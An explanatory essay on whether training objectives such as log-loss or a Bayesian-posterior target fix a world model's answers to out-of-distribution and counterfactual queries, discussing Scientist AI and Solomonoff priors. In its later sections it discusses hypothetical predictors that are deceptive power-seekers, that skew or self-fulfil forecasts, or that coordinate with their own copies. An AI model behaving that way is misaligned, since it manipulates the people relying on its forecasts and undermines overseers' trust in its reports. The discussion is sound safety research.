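# Predictive accuracy of world models on counterfactual and out-of-distribution queries

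## What log-loss settles and what it leaves open

A world model is a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, including statements about the results of events and actions. A weather service's forecasting program is a narrow world model. A large language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, comes close to being a very broad world model, because the next word of a news report or a lab notebook depends on what happened. People query a world model for the probability of a statement y given a context x, such as the probability that the 8:15 train arrives on time given that it is an ordinary weekday.

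Engineers mostly build world models by training them on records. The model makes a forecast for each recorded context, a formula computes a penalty by comparing the forecast with the recorded outcome, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. The resulting model can be very accurate about situations that resemble the records. But many queries that people care about have no counterpart in the records, because nobody has tried the policy or the disaster has no precedent. The quality of the answers to those queries matters in AI safety, where some researchers want to build systems that only predict. They argue that prediction gives training an exact target and that human values do not. Whether the target stays exact for queries the records don't cover depends first on what the training penalty measures.

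### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. Most modern world models use log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If a forecast gives a train a 0.7 probability of being on time and it is on time, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the train is late, the penalty is −ln 0.3, or 1.204 nats. If a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens, the penalty is infinite.

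The theory of proper scoring rules began with weather forecasting. In 1950 Brier looked for a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, and in 1956 McCarthy stated the general property (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Log-loss is strictly proper, which means that every forecast other than the true probabilities has a worse expected score.

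Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute loss as an example. This penalty is the distance between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 for "on time" and 0 for "late". If the true probability of "on time" is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so the best forecast is 1, and a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 has a higher expected penalty than one who claims to be certain.

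*The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the forecasting software library scoringrules, points out that the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Log-loss still fixes the whole forecast for any context that keeps coming up, because the probabilities must add up to one and each possible outcome occurs over many repetitions. Log-loss has trouble with things that did not happen because some contexts do not come up, not because it ignores the other outcomes within a context.

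### Where the penalty falls

Let P be the process that generates the data and Q the world model. In a given context x, the expected log-loss is −Σ P(y | x) ln Q(y | x), summed over the possible outcomes y. Adding and subtracting Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x) splits this into two parts:

expected loss in x = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x) + Σ P(y | x) ln [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]

The first part is the entropy of the outcome, the unpredictability that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on Q. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's forecast is from the true probabilities. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, which is why log-loss is strictly proper.

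Training does not look at one context, though. It averages over all of them, each weighted by how often it occurs:

expected loss = average entropy + Σ P(x) · KL(x)

The results in this section all follow from weighting the error in each context x by its probability P(x). A context with probability zero therefore adds nothing to the expected loss, however large its error. Waghmare and Ziegel state a general theorem that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a family of conditional forecasts has the lowest expected score exactly when it matches the true conditional probabilities "almost surely", meaning in all contexts except a set whose total probability is zero. Switching from log-loss to another strictly proper rule therefore doesn't change the result.

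The support of the training distribution is the set of situations with probability above zero under it. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, each exact value has probability zero, so the definition applies to small ranges of values instead. An out-of-distribution query is about a situation outside the support, or one inside it that is so rare that it has little weight in training.

Two models can both reach the lowest possible expected log-loss and still give opposite answers about situations that never appear in the data. Suppose both predict whether the 8:15 train will be on time. On ordinary days, both give a probability of 0.7, which is correct. On days when the river has flooded the line, the first gives 0.01 and the second gives 0.99. If the data only ever include ordinary days, both have an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats, which is the entropy and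 therefore the lowest value any model can reach.

Now suppose the flood has a probability of one in a million, and the correct answer on such a day is 0.01. The second predictor's error now adds to its expected loss. Its KL in the flood context is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, which is large for one forecast but averages only about 4.5 millionths of a nat over all days. A third predictor that is right about the flood but gives 0.7014 instead of 0.7 on ordinary days would have a slightly higher average, so getting the flood backwards is the smaller error by the average loss that training minimises.

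### A bound, and where it stops being useful

The same formula limits how large the model's average excess loss can be on any class of queries. Let e be the model's average excess loss over all queries, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the entropy, and let p be the total probability of the class. The sum of P(x) · KL(x) over the whole support is e, and no term is negative, so the terms in the class sum to at most e. Dividing by p shows that the average excess loss within the class is at most e/p. This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because the second train predictor reaches it, with an average excess loss of 4.5 millionths overall and 4.5 on a class of probability one millionth.

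This is a real guarantee for common queries. If a model's average excess is 0.01 nats, its average excess on a class that makes up a tenth of the data is at most 0.1 nats. For a class with probability one in a million, the bound is 10,000 nats, which excludes very little. By comparison, a predictor that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question has an excess of at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The model's bound rises above that level when the class makes up less than about 1.4 per cent of the data, and the guarantee then no longer rules out a model that does worse than this predictor.

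A small enough e would guarantee good average accuracy even on rare queries. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.02 nats keeps a yes-or-no forecast within 0.1 of the true probability. For the bound alone to guarantee an average of 0.02 nats on the one-in-a-million class, e would have to be 20 billionths of a nat. It would be hard to confirm that a model had reached that level, because e is the total loss minus the entropy. Developers can measure the total loss, but the entropy of something like human writing is unknown. A model may do far better on rare queries than the bound guarantees, but something other than the average loss would then be responsible.

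### Absent from the sample, absent from the support

So far P has been the process that generates the data. Actual training uses a finite sample from P, so a situation that P can produce may still be missing by chance. If a flooded line has a probability of one in a million per day, a record of 100,000 days has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no flood, and a record of a million days still has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A flood missing from the record adds no penalty in training, just like a flood that the process can never produce.

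A flood inside the support has a definite best forecast under log-loss, and a long enough record will reveal it, although that record may need to cover thousands of years (a million days is more than 2,700 years). Statisticians can speed this up by weighting. Scoringrules describes rules that count high-impact outcomes more heavily, and a developer can similarly count rare examples many times over. Neither more data nor weighting helps outside the support, because log-loss applies no penalty there for a weight to multiply.

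The support is the set of things that can both happen and get into the data. If the railway closes the line during floods and keeps no punctuality records on those days, floods lie outside the support even if the river floods every spring. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare a language model's data collection to a camera. The model learns to predict what the camera shows, which is whatever people write down, publish and leave for a developer to scrape. They write that there is no channel through which to ask the model about something that could never have entered the training data by that route.

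### Four kinds of uncovered query

Queries can fall outside the data for different reasons, and the reasons matter because some of them go away with time or effort.

Unprecedented conditions are the clearest case of a gap in the data. A baker with ten years of sales figures wants to know how much bread to bake on the first day of a citywide water cut, but the figures include no such day. That day's sales will fill the gap, but only after the baker has acted on the first forecast.

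An interventional query asks what follows if someone sets a quantity from outside, written do(X = x), rather than observing it. Suppose a kiosk cuts its ice-cream prices only on cold days. Its sales records then pair low prices with low sales, and minimizing log-loss on these records determines the answer to "how many sales, given that the price is low?" But the owner wants to know how much she would sell if she cut the price whatever the weather, and her records don't contain that answer. If she tossed a coin each morning to set the price, the new data would begin to provide it.

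Counterfactual queries are about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. For example, if someone takes a painkiller and their headache is gone within the hour, we might want to know whether it would have gone anyway. Experiments on other people's headaches do not let us observe this one without the pill. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider systems that only answer questions and warn that, because nobody can verify a counterfactual outcome from outside, training may also favour a picture of the counterfactual world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate.

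Some events would leave nobody able to score the forecast. Suppose a sailor crossing an ocean alone writes down each morning the chance that the boat will sink by nightfall, and the true chance is one in a thousand. Only logbooks from boats that stayed afloat reach a library, so the forecast with the lowest log-loss on those logbooks is zero. Training on them therefore rewards a wrong answer instead of leaving the question open. The same bias affects forecasts of a catastrophe that would kill everyone who keeps records.

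A query can be of several kinds at once. For example, "Would closing every airport in the world in January 2020 have stopped the pandemic?" is about an unprecedented intervention in a case whose outcome is known.

### The precise-target argument

The case for building predictors rests on strict propriety, which makes the true probability the only optimum of the training objective. Training a system to pursue human goals requires expressing those goals as a mathematical function. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can do this exhaustively, because human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases implicit. Developers therefore use a proxy, typically a reward model, which is a second system that learns from feedback what people prefer. The proxy only tends to agree with what people want, and a system that becomes very good at raising the proxy's score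 may do so precisely where the two disagree. Further optimisation therefore brings a predictor closer to what its makers want, but might carry a goal-seeking system away from it. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, has based a design called Scientist AI on this difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents goal misspecification as a fundamental difficulty in aligning AI and proposes a training objective with a unique solution. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into a system would be enough to make it safe, and that changing the training objective is the way to build it in.

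For common queries within the support of the training data, the argument is sound with respect to the target. There are three competing positions on whether it extends to queries outside that support.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, hold that the training objective can determine a model's answers even to queries that have zero probability under the training distribution. Their target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior over rival theories once the data have been taken into account, rather than the frequencies in the data. They require an objective that only the posterior minimises, on every query the system can receive. This is meant to get around a difficulty that Bengio notes in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which is that a model ordinarily needs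 examples of the variables on which people will later query it.

On the second position, the target constrains a model only where there are data. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". Rubi and Johannes likewise start from the fact that many policies reach the same minimal loss on the training set but generalise differently. Someone who takes this view can agree that the target is precise but will consider that irrelevant, since the two train predictors both meet it.

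The third position accepts that the objective does not determine answers outside the data, but denies that those answers are therefore arbitrary. A learner has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one of the many answers that fit its data equally well. An actual learning method given records of snow, storms and fallen trees on the line would probably arrive at the first of the two train predictors. If so, that result is due to the method and those other records, and how far to trust the answer depends on how learners generalise.

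## The case that a Bayesian posterior gives every query a target

Two models that make predictions about trains get the same log-loss on records without floods if they agree about ordinary days, even if they disagree about floods. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the February 2025 paper that introduced Scientist AI, attributes this to standard training objectives, under which a learner does just as well by putting all its belief in one of several equally good explanations as by spreading it over all of them. To remove this freedom, Bengio and colleagues want training to compare each forecast with the probability that follows from weighing every theory against the records, instead of with the recorded outcome. That probability exists for a flood even when the records contain no floods.

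The 2025 design has two neural networks. One generates causal theories that explain the data, and the other, the inference machine, answers queries by averaging over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* formalizes this idea. Its central object is the Predictor, a world model that takes a query (x, y) and returns a probability for y given x. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a new mathematical framework, which is fair because the paper consists of definitions, proofs and informal arguments and leaves empirical tests for later.

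### Statements, theories and weights

The construction begins with statements, which describe something definite about the world and so are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is also a statement, but "Red is the best color" is not. Each statement has a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A query can be about any combination of statements formed with "and" and "not".

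Most text reports what people claimed, and people are often wrong. Before training, software therefore records measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and everything else as communication acts, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the true statement that the society's FAQ contained this claim in 2025. Bengio calls this step a "truthification pipeline", and he told 80,000 Hours that only the data processing and the training objective have to change.

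In this framework, a theory is a causal model. For each variable, it specifies the direct causes, some random noise, and a function that computes the variable's value from these inputs. There are far too many variables to list, so a theory is a computer program that returns the function for any given variable. A function has a value for every input, including inputs that no record contains, so the theory gives an answer even to uncovered queries, for which a table of recorded frequencies would have no entry.

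The prior gives every theory some probability, but less to theories with longer descriptions. In the 2025 paper this probability falls exponentially with the length of the description in bits. In the simplest version each extra bit halves it. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data:

weight of theory W = 2^(−length of W) × P(data | W) / (the same product summed over all theories)

The posterior answer to a query is the average of the theories' answers, using these weights:

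answer = Σ weight(W) × P(y | x, W)

### A dam at an unrecorded water level

Suppose a dam's records cover thousands of days with water levels up to 30 metres, and an engineer wants the probability that the dam fails if the water reaches 34 metres. Two theories are still plausible. Under the erosion theory, water above 32 metres washes out a sandy layer, and the probability of failure at 34 metres is 0.9. Under the load theory, only the weight of the water matters, and the probability is 0.1. Both theories give the same probability to everything in the records and to the water reaching 34 metres. An ordinary predictor could answer 0.9, 0.1 or anything else without changing its log-loss on the records.

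Let the erosion theory take 10 bits to describe and the load theory 13. Real theories would take far more, but only the difference matters. Since the records do not separate the theories, the ratio of their weights stays where the prior put it, at 2^(−10) to 2^(−13), or 8 to 1. The weights are therefore 8/9 and 1/9, and the posterior answer is

8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 0.1 = 0.81

If the erosion theory takes 13 bits and the load theory 10, the weights swap and the answer is

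1/9 × 0.9 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Given the theories, their lengths and the records, the only correct posterior answer is 0.81. A Predictor that answers 0.9 is off by 0.09, an error that log-loss on the records can't measure.

But 0.81 does not estimate how often such a dam would fail at 34 metres. If one of the two theories is true, the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and the posterior answer matches neither. The answer also changed from 0.81 to 0.19 although the dam and its records stayed the same. Description lengths depend on the language used to write the theories down. The 2025 paper concedes that the choice of language is an important question, and critics of the approach emphasize it much more.

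Averaging still has a practical advantage over picking the best theory. With the swapped lengths, the load theory has most of the weight. An engineer who relies on it alone estimates the risk at 0.1, while the posterior gives 0.19. If the rule is to lower the reservoir whenever the risk exceeds 0.15, only the posterior estimate triggers it. For this reason, the 2025 paper recommends that when one of two equally good explanations predicts harm, the system should report the probability of harm averaged across both.

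### An objective with one minimum

A well-defined answer is useful for training only if the training objective rewards it. The 2026 paper requires an objective J that equals zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every query in a fixed family, and is above zero otherwise. A Predictor that gets every ordinary query right and only the dam query wrong would still have a J above zero.

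It may seem odd that training can score an answer when there is no outcome to compare it with. It can do so because everything needed to calculate the answer is available, namely the length of each theory and the probability each theory gives to the records. Let w be the weight that a network gives to the erosion theory, in the original version with 10 and 13 bits, and let q be its answer to the failure query. One possible penalty is

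(ln [w / (1 − w)] − ln 8)² + (q − [0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)])²

This is zero only when w = 8/9 and q = 0.81. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the dam fails.

The posterior weights are easy to calculate for two theories, but not for an unlimited number, because nobody can add up the total in Bayes' rule. The 2025 paper proposes using generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. Here the objects are theories, and each theory's score is its prior times the probability of the data under that theory. Developers can compute this score for one theory at a time, without knowing the total. When the training loss is exactly zero, the network produces theories with exactly their posterior probabilities. The 2026 paper treats the existence of J as a requirement for any concrete design and refers to this line of work for ways to meet it.

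Log-loss weights each context by its frequency, whereas the new objective, J in the 2026 paper, is an average over training queries that the developers choose, and at least a set share of those queries must be about safety. The bound for classes of queries carries over, with shares of the training queries in place of natural frequencies. If the average penalty is e and queries about dams at extreme levels make up 1 per cent of training queries, the average penalty on them is at most 100e. With a posterior target, such weighting also works outside the support, which it does not with log-loss. Any single query in an enormous family will still have a tiny share, so a low average penalty guarantees little about that query unless the penalties on related queries also constrain it.

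Some queries still get no target. The posterior probability of y given x is undefined if x has probability zero given the data. Suppose a record states that the dam held in 1998. A query that begins "given that the dam failed in 1998" contradicts the record, so any answer would satisfy the objective. The 2025 paper acknowledges this problem and proposes excluding contradictory queries. But a counterfactual query, taken literally, usually contradicts the records in this way, so it must be reformulated before the posterior can answer it. The gap is smaller for interventional queries. The 2026 paper requires the Predictor to answer queries, written with do(), about the effects of releasing its own predictions, but notes that these expressions are not yet part of its formal language. "Every query" therefore means every query in the chosen family whose condition is consistent with the data.

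### Generalization as a matter of computation

Once developers have chosen a prior and a dataset, the posterior answer to a query has a definite value, even if nobody knows it. Like the ten-billionth digit of π, it is found by calculation. A new observation would not help with that calculation, because adding it to the dataset would change the question.

This supports the position's boldest claim, that generalization from training to deployment becomes an optimization problem limited by computation if the objective covers the deployment queries as well as the recorded ones. More training on a record without floods would never correct the train predictor that gets floods backwards. With the broader objective, an answer that differs from the posterior makes J greater than zero, and further training can reduce it.

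The 2025 paper illustrates this with the board game Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. A program that learns only from human games has a limited supply of examples, while AlphaGo could practise on as many games as its developers had the computing power to generate from the rules. Bengio and colleagues want to train the inference machine the same way, on examples that the theories generate. The erosion theory can produce thousands of imaginary floods at 34 metres, even though the records contain none.

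Those imaginary floods teach a network what follows from the erosion theory, but they provide no evidence that the theory is true. Unlimited computation would bring the Predictor's answer to 0.81, and moving it closer to the truth would then take evidence. Suppose engineers drill into the dam and get a result that is eight times as probable under the load theory as under the erosion theory. This cancels the erosion theory's three-bit advantage, and the posterior answer becomes 0.5. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring it down to 0.19. The claim about computation therefore applies only to the gap between the Predictor and the posterior, not to the gap between the posterior and the truth.

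For many decisions, an approximation to the posterior is enough. The prior and the data determine whether the statement "the posterior probability of failure is below one half" is true or false, even if the dam's future is uncertain. If the Predictor outputs 0.78 and its error is at most 0.05, the posterior lies between 0.73 and 0.83, so the statement is false. The 2026 paper bases its rules for risk thresholds on margins of this kind.

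The 2025 paper describes two problems caused by finite computation. The first is that a network has to find the good theories before it can weigh them, which the paper compares to searching for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. If training never finds the load theory, the network will answer 0.9, and the penalty on the theories it did find may be close to zero. The paper suggests supplying all existing human theories as candidates. This would keep the system from overlooking what people already know, but it might still fail to find anything better.

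The other problem is that some theories take a lot of computation to use. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability that the theory assigns to the data, which it can only approximate when the theory is complicated. The paper predicts that poor approximations will make such theories look worse than they are. It presents this as partly a benefit, because the same effect explains why chemists use chemistry instead of deriving everything from quantum physics. For an uncovered query, it may also push the answer away from the ideal posterior and towards what the theories that need less computation imply. It is unknown how large these effects would be in a general-purpose system. Researchers had so far tried these methods only on theories from particular domains, with descriptions short enough for networks much smaller than those in frontier AI.

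### How an unobserved statement receives a training signal

The dam example assumed the theories were given. A system that learns from text has to build them from records mostly about what people said, and many of the relevant facts never appear as observations.

Suppose nobody has looked inside the dam, but two engineers independently report that its core has cracked. The data contain two communication acts and no observation of the core. The 2026 paper requires that the possible explanations for any assertion include the truth of the asserted claim. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, such as a faulty instrument or an engineer who wants a bigger repair budget. The Predictor gives each of these unobserved statements a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements account for the recorded data.

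Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the core has a 0.1 probability of being cracked before anyone reports on it. An engineer reports a crack with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.05 if there isn't. The probability of getting both reports is then 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 0.066, of which 0.064 comes from the case where the crack is real. Two records of what people wrote therefore raise the probability of a crack inside the dam from 0.1 to 0.97.

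Including the crack in the theory also has to raise the probability of the data enough to offset the longer description. A theory that omits the crack and treats the reports as unrelated would give each report a probability of 0.125, and the pair a probability of 0.016. Including the crack makes the data about four times as probable, which offsets two extra bits of description. If the same crack also explains seepage measurements, a repair order and an article in another language, it offsets many more. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect theories that contain facts about the world to have higher posterior probability than theories that contain only facts about what people say.

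But suppose the second engineer copied the first one's report. A theory with copying and no crack gives the two reports a probability of about 0.125, higher than the 0.066 above. This situation is common because popular errors spread by copying. Source details and independent measurements can separate the two theories, so the framework records both. Whether they do so often enough is an empirical question. The 2026 paper lists as an assumption that factual explanations dominate, and suggests testing this by inspecting what the Explainer proposes.

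The Predictor's answers also constrain one another. If it assigns probability 0.97 to a crack, 0.5 to failure given a crack, and 0.01 to failure without one, then the rules of probability require it to assign about 0.49 to failure. An answer of 0.1 to the direct question would be inconsistent with the other three and would make J higher. An observation about cracks can therefore affect an answer about failures. The prior and the data still have to select the right answers, since someone who believes in a flat Earth can be perfectly consistent.

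### Mechanisms shared between past and future

The 2026 paper requires that for every variable about the future there be a variable about the past with the identical causal mechanism, meaning the same function from causes and noise to result. Without this requirement, the laws of nature might change, and even a well-supported theory of the past would give no information about next year. For example, the function that determines whether the dam fails next spring must also have determined whether it failed on each recorded day. Records of ordinary days are therefore evidence about the function that applies on a day unlike any of them.

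This rules out many theories that fit the data perfectly, such as the theory that dams behave normally until the end of 2026 and then dissolve. Scientists make the same assumption whenever they apply a law of physics to the future, and few critics would object to it.

Assuming that past and future share a mechanism does not rule out either of the two dam theories, because both describe a function that stays the same over time. The two functions agree up to 30 metres but differ at 34 metres. The assumption lets us apply what the records show about the function to the future, but the records are evidence about its values at 34 metres only if something else in the theory connects those values to recorded ones. If a theory explains the dam through the strength of sand and clay, laboratory tests of those materials can supply the connection. It's much harder to say what the corresponding tests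 would be for a one-off social or political event.

### What the argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove some of their results, but they assume four conditions needed to get from a well-defined target to accurate answers in deployment.

The case depends on the assumption that some theory in the class is correct, so that taking it as given would yield the true probabilities. This is easy to grant if theories can be programs of any length, because the class then covers every scientific model that a computer can run. But the assumption doesn't determine how soon the correct theory would outweigh its rivals. If the correct theory is 1,000 bits longer than a simpler rival, it has to outperform the rival by a total of 693 nats of log-loss before their weights are equal. At 0.01 nats per record, that takes about 69,000 records. If the extra bits describe something that happens only above 32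 metres, no number of records from below 30 metres will make up the difference.

The data must also be informative, which means that as the dataset grows, it must reveal everything about the correct theory that the observable variables could reveal. Observable variables are those with some chance of entering the data, together with whatever follows from them. If no record will ever cover a level above 30 metres, and no borehole or laboratory test bears on the difference, the data will never distinguish the two dam theories, but the requirement is still met.

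The Predictor may also interpret a query differently from the person asking it. An engineer might use "the dam fails" to mean a collapse, while the network's version of the phrase might also cover a serious leak. The 2026 paper assumes that with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently exclude the intended meaning. It cites the skill of existing language models in support, but adds that linguistic skill alone does not guarantee that a phrase refers to the right thing. It proposes tests with paraphrases and translations, and with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone claimed.

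The last assumption is that training brings the Predictor's answers close to the posterior on the queries people put to it in deployment. More exactly, the share of those queries with an error above some tolerance goes to zero as training continues, and so does the tolerance. This comes very close to assuming the conclusion, since the paper's result that unwarranted confidence becomes rare follows from it in a few lines. A unique minimum determines where perfect training would end, but it does not show that a real network gets there, or that it gets there at a similar speed on unusual queries.

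Because the assumption is about shares of queries, the guarantee is too. Bengio and colleagues warn that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare this to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. The dam at 34 metres fits this description. If people ask a million questions about ordinary water levels for every one about 34 metres, the Predictor can be wrong about 34 metres and still have an excellent record. Developers can give such queries more weight in training if they think of them in advance.

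A perfectly trained Predictor may also miss a hazard, because the posterior itself may miss it. Suppose the erosion theory is true but takes 13 bits to describe, while the load theory takes 10. A Predictor with J equal to zero would then put the probability of failure at 0.19, when the true probability is 0.9. The 2026 paper states that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the class of theories is wrong, and that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior assesses hazards correctly. Its wider safety argument therefore separately assumes that releasing the posterior's own answers through a filter for risky ones would be acceptably safe.

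## The case that the target ends where the data end

A posterior gives every consistent query a definite answer, but only after someone has chosen a prior. The opposing argument starts from that choice. Its proponents agree that log-loss determines a model's answers where there are data. They argue that something else determines its answers to queries the data don't cover, and that nobody should trust those answers without knowing what determines them.

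### What a low loss tells us about a model

Hubinger and colleagues consider careful prompting of predictive models the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models. Their warning about arbitrary behaviour off-distribution applies when we know nothing about a model except its training, since very different systems can reach the same low loss. The possibilities they list for a large language model include a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks a person to imitate, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. All of these could assign the same probabilities to ordinary text. On a prompt unlike anything in training, the heuristics might produce nonsense, while the deceptive agent might produce whatever served its goals.

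Hubinger and colleagues therefore add an assumption about what is inside the model. They picture the model using hidden states that represent parts of the world to predict what its data source would show next. In a reply to a reader, they call this picture a conceptual handle and say they don't expect to find it literally implemented. They expect training to find a predictor more easily than it finds other systems because prediction is a simple goal. This may be right, but it is a claim about which model training tends to find among those with the same low loss.

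Rubi and Johannes describe differences that training would not reveal. They consider a question-answering system that learns from historical records, in which its own forecasts never affected the outcomes. One system might forecast what will actually happen, including people's reactions to the forecast, while another might forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The two agree on every record, but they can disagree about tomorrow's share prices if investors trade on the answer. The records also don't distinguish a system that treats each question in isolation from one that skews its answers to get easier questions later. A system might also act to make its earlier forecasts come true, or take into account that copies of itself are answering similar questions, without any change in its training loss.

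Their subtlest case involves honesty. Suppose people trust a system and react to its forecasts, so that forecasting an 80 per cent chance of some event makes the chance 80 per cent, and forecasting 30 per cent makes it 30 per cent. An honest reporter has no reason to prefer either forecast. A system that minimizes its expected log-loss prefers the 80 per cent forecast, because its expected loss is 0.500 nats, compared with 0.611 for the other. Log-loss is strictly proper, which makes the target precise on the records. It also makes the honest reporter and the loss-minimizer give identical answers in training, so those answers can't be used to tell the two systems apart.

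Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting is the more likely result because both systems have to estimate the probabilities, but only the loss-minimizer must also calculate what to report. Like Hubinger and colleagues' argument, this relies on simplicity to choose between models with the same loss.

### The argument in steps

The general argument is that many predictors reach the lowest possible loss, and some of them disagree on queries the data do not cover. The loss therefore does not determine a trained model's answer to such a query.

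The first premise holds for any sufficiently flexible learner, because changing its answers outside the support does not increase its training error. The second premise can fail if the developer allows only a narrow class of models. Suppose a model of taxi fares must be a straight line, with a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre. Exact fares for trips of 2 and 5 kilometres then determine the line, and every model that fits them exactly gives the same fare for a trip of 300 kilometres. These models agree because the developer allowed only straight lines, and if the taxi company charges a flat rate above 100 kilometres, they are all wrong about the 300-kilometre trip.

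Many models can fit the records equally well under log-loss yet give conflicting answers to an uncovered query, so even an exact fit is no reason to trust any one of them. This doesn't imply that answers to uncovered queries are random, or even that they are usually wrong.

### A prior, and the language it is written in

Bengio and colleagues can reply that their objective compares the model with a posterior, which determines the answer. This is correct, but it is the prior that now settles what the loss could not. Their prior favours theories with short descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

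The most general version of such a prior comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. Take a universal computer, which is one that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Every pattern that a computer can generate has a program, so M rules none out in advance. But the programs' lengths depend on which universal computer runs them, and choosing that computer has the same role as choosing the description language.

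Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In one dated version, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is the shorter theory in English but the longer one in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", because "green" has to be defined there as "grue if first examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise".

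If the green theory is 20 bits shorter than the grue theory in the first language and 20 bits longer in the second, the prior odds are about a million to one for green in the first language and a million to one against it in the second. Another thousand green emeralds in 2029 would not change either set of odds, because both theories predict them equally well. One green emerald first examined in 2030 would refute the grue theory in either language.

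Requiring past and future to share a mechanism excludes this theory, but not theories in which the switch depends on something other than the date. A language could have a short word for "rises with the dose up to the largest dose on record, and falls after that".

### How large the effect of the language can be

A program that translates descriptions from one universal language into another has a fixed length of c bits, so any theory's shortest description is at most c bits longer in the second language than in the first. Theorists often cite this result, the invariance theorem, as a reason not to worry about the choice of language, but how strong a reason it is depends on the query.

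For covered queries it gives a lot. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, a paper on which variants of Solomonoff's prior work, states the main result as follows. If ρ is the process that produces the data and K(ρ) is the length of its shortest description, then

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the total log-loss of M exceeds that of the true process by at most K(ρ) × ln 2, however long the record is. Using a language in which the description of the true process is 1,000 bits longer raises this limit by 693 nats, or less than 0.0007 nats per record over a million records.

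The answer to an uncovered query depends on the odds between theories that fit the records equally well, and those odds depend on the difference between the theories' lengths. If translating between two languages takes 10 bits in each direction, switching languages can shorten one theory by 10 bits and lengthen the other by 10, which changes the odds by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. This translation constant becomes negligible per record, but it can still determine the answer to an uncovered query, and more records of the same kind will not reduce its effect.

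### What the convergence theorems promise

In the strongest theorem on this subject, two forecasters start from different universal priors and observe the same sequence. As they observe more of it, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero, though Neth, who sets out the result, notes that this holds only "almost surely". If a computable process generates the sequence, each forecaster's predictions also converge to the best possible ones.

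These results concern the limit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that after any short sequence, one can choose a universal computer that predicts any finite continuation. The theorem does not specify a point by which two given forecasters must agree.

The theorem also guarantees little about conditional queries when the condition is improbable. Suppose two forecasters both give a probability of one in a million to a record solar storm next year, but one thinks such a storm would knock out the power grid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their probabilities for a record storm that knocks out the grid differ by less than a millionth, so by the theorem's measure they may have almost completely converged. In general, if both give a condition the probability p, and the largest gap between their probabilities for any event is d, their answers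 given that condition can differ by as much as d/p. The answers converge if storms keep occurring at a steady rate, because d falls while p does not. If no storm ever comes, p can fall as well, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the query.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how permanent a prior's effect can be. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but generally not the results of actions it never takes.

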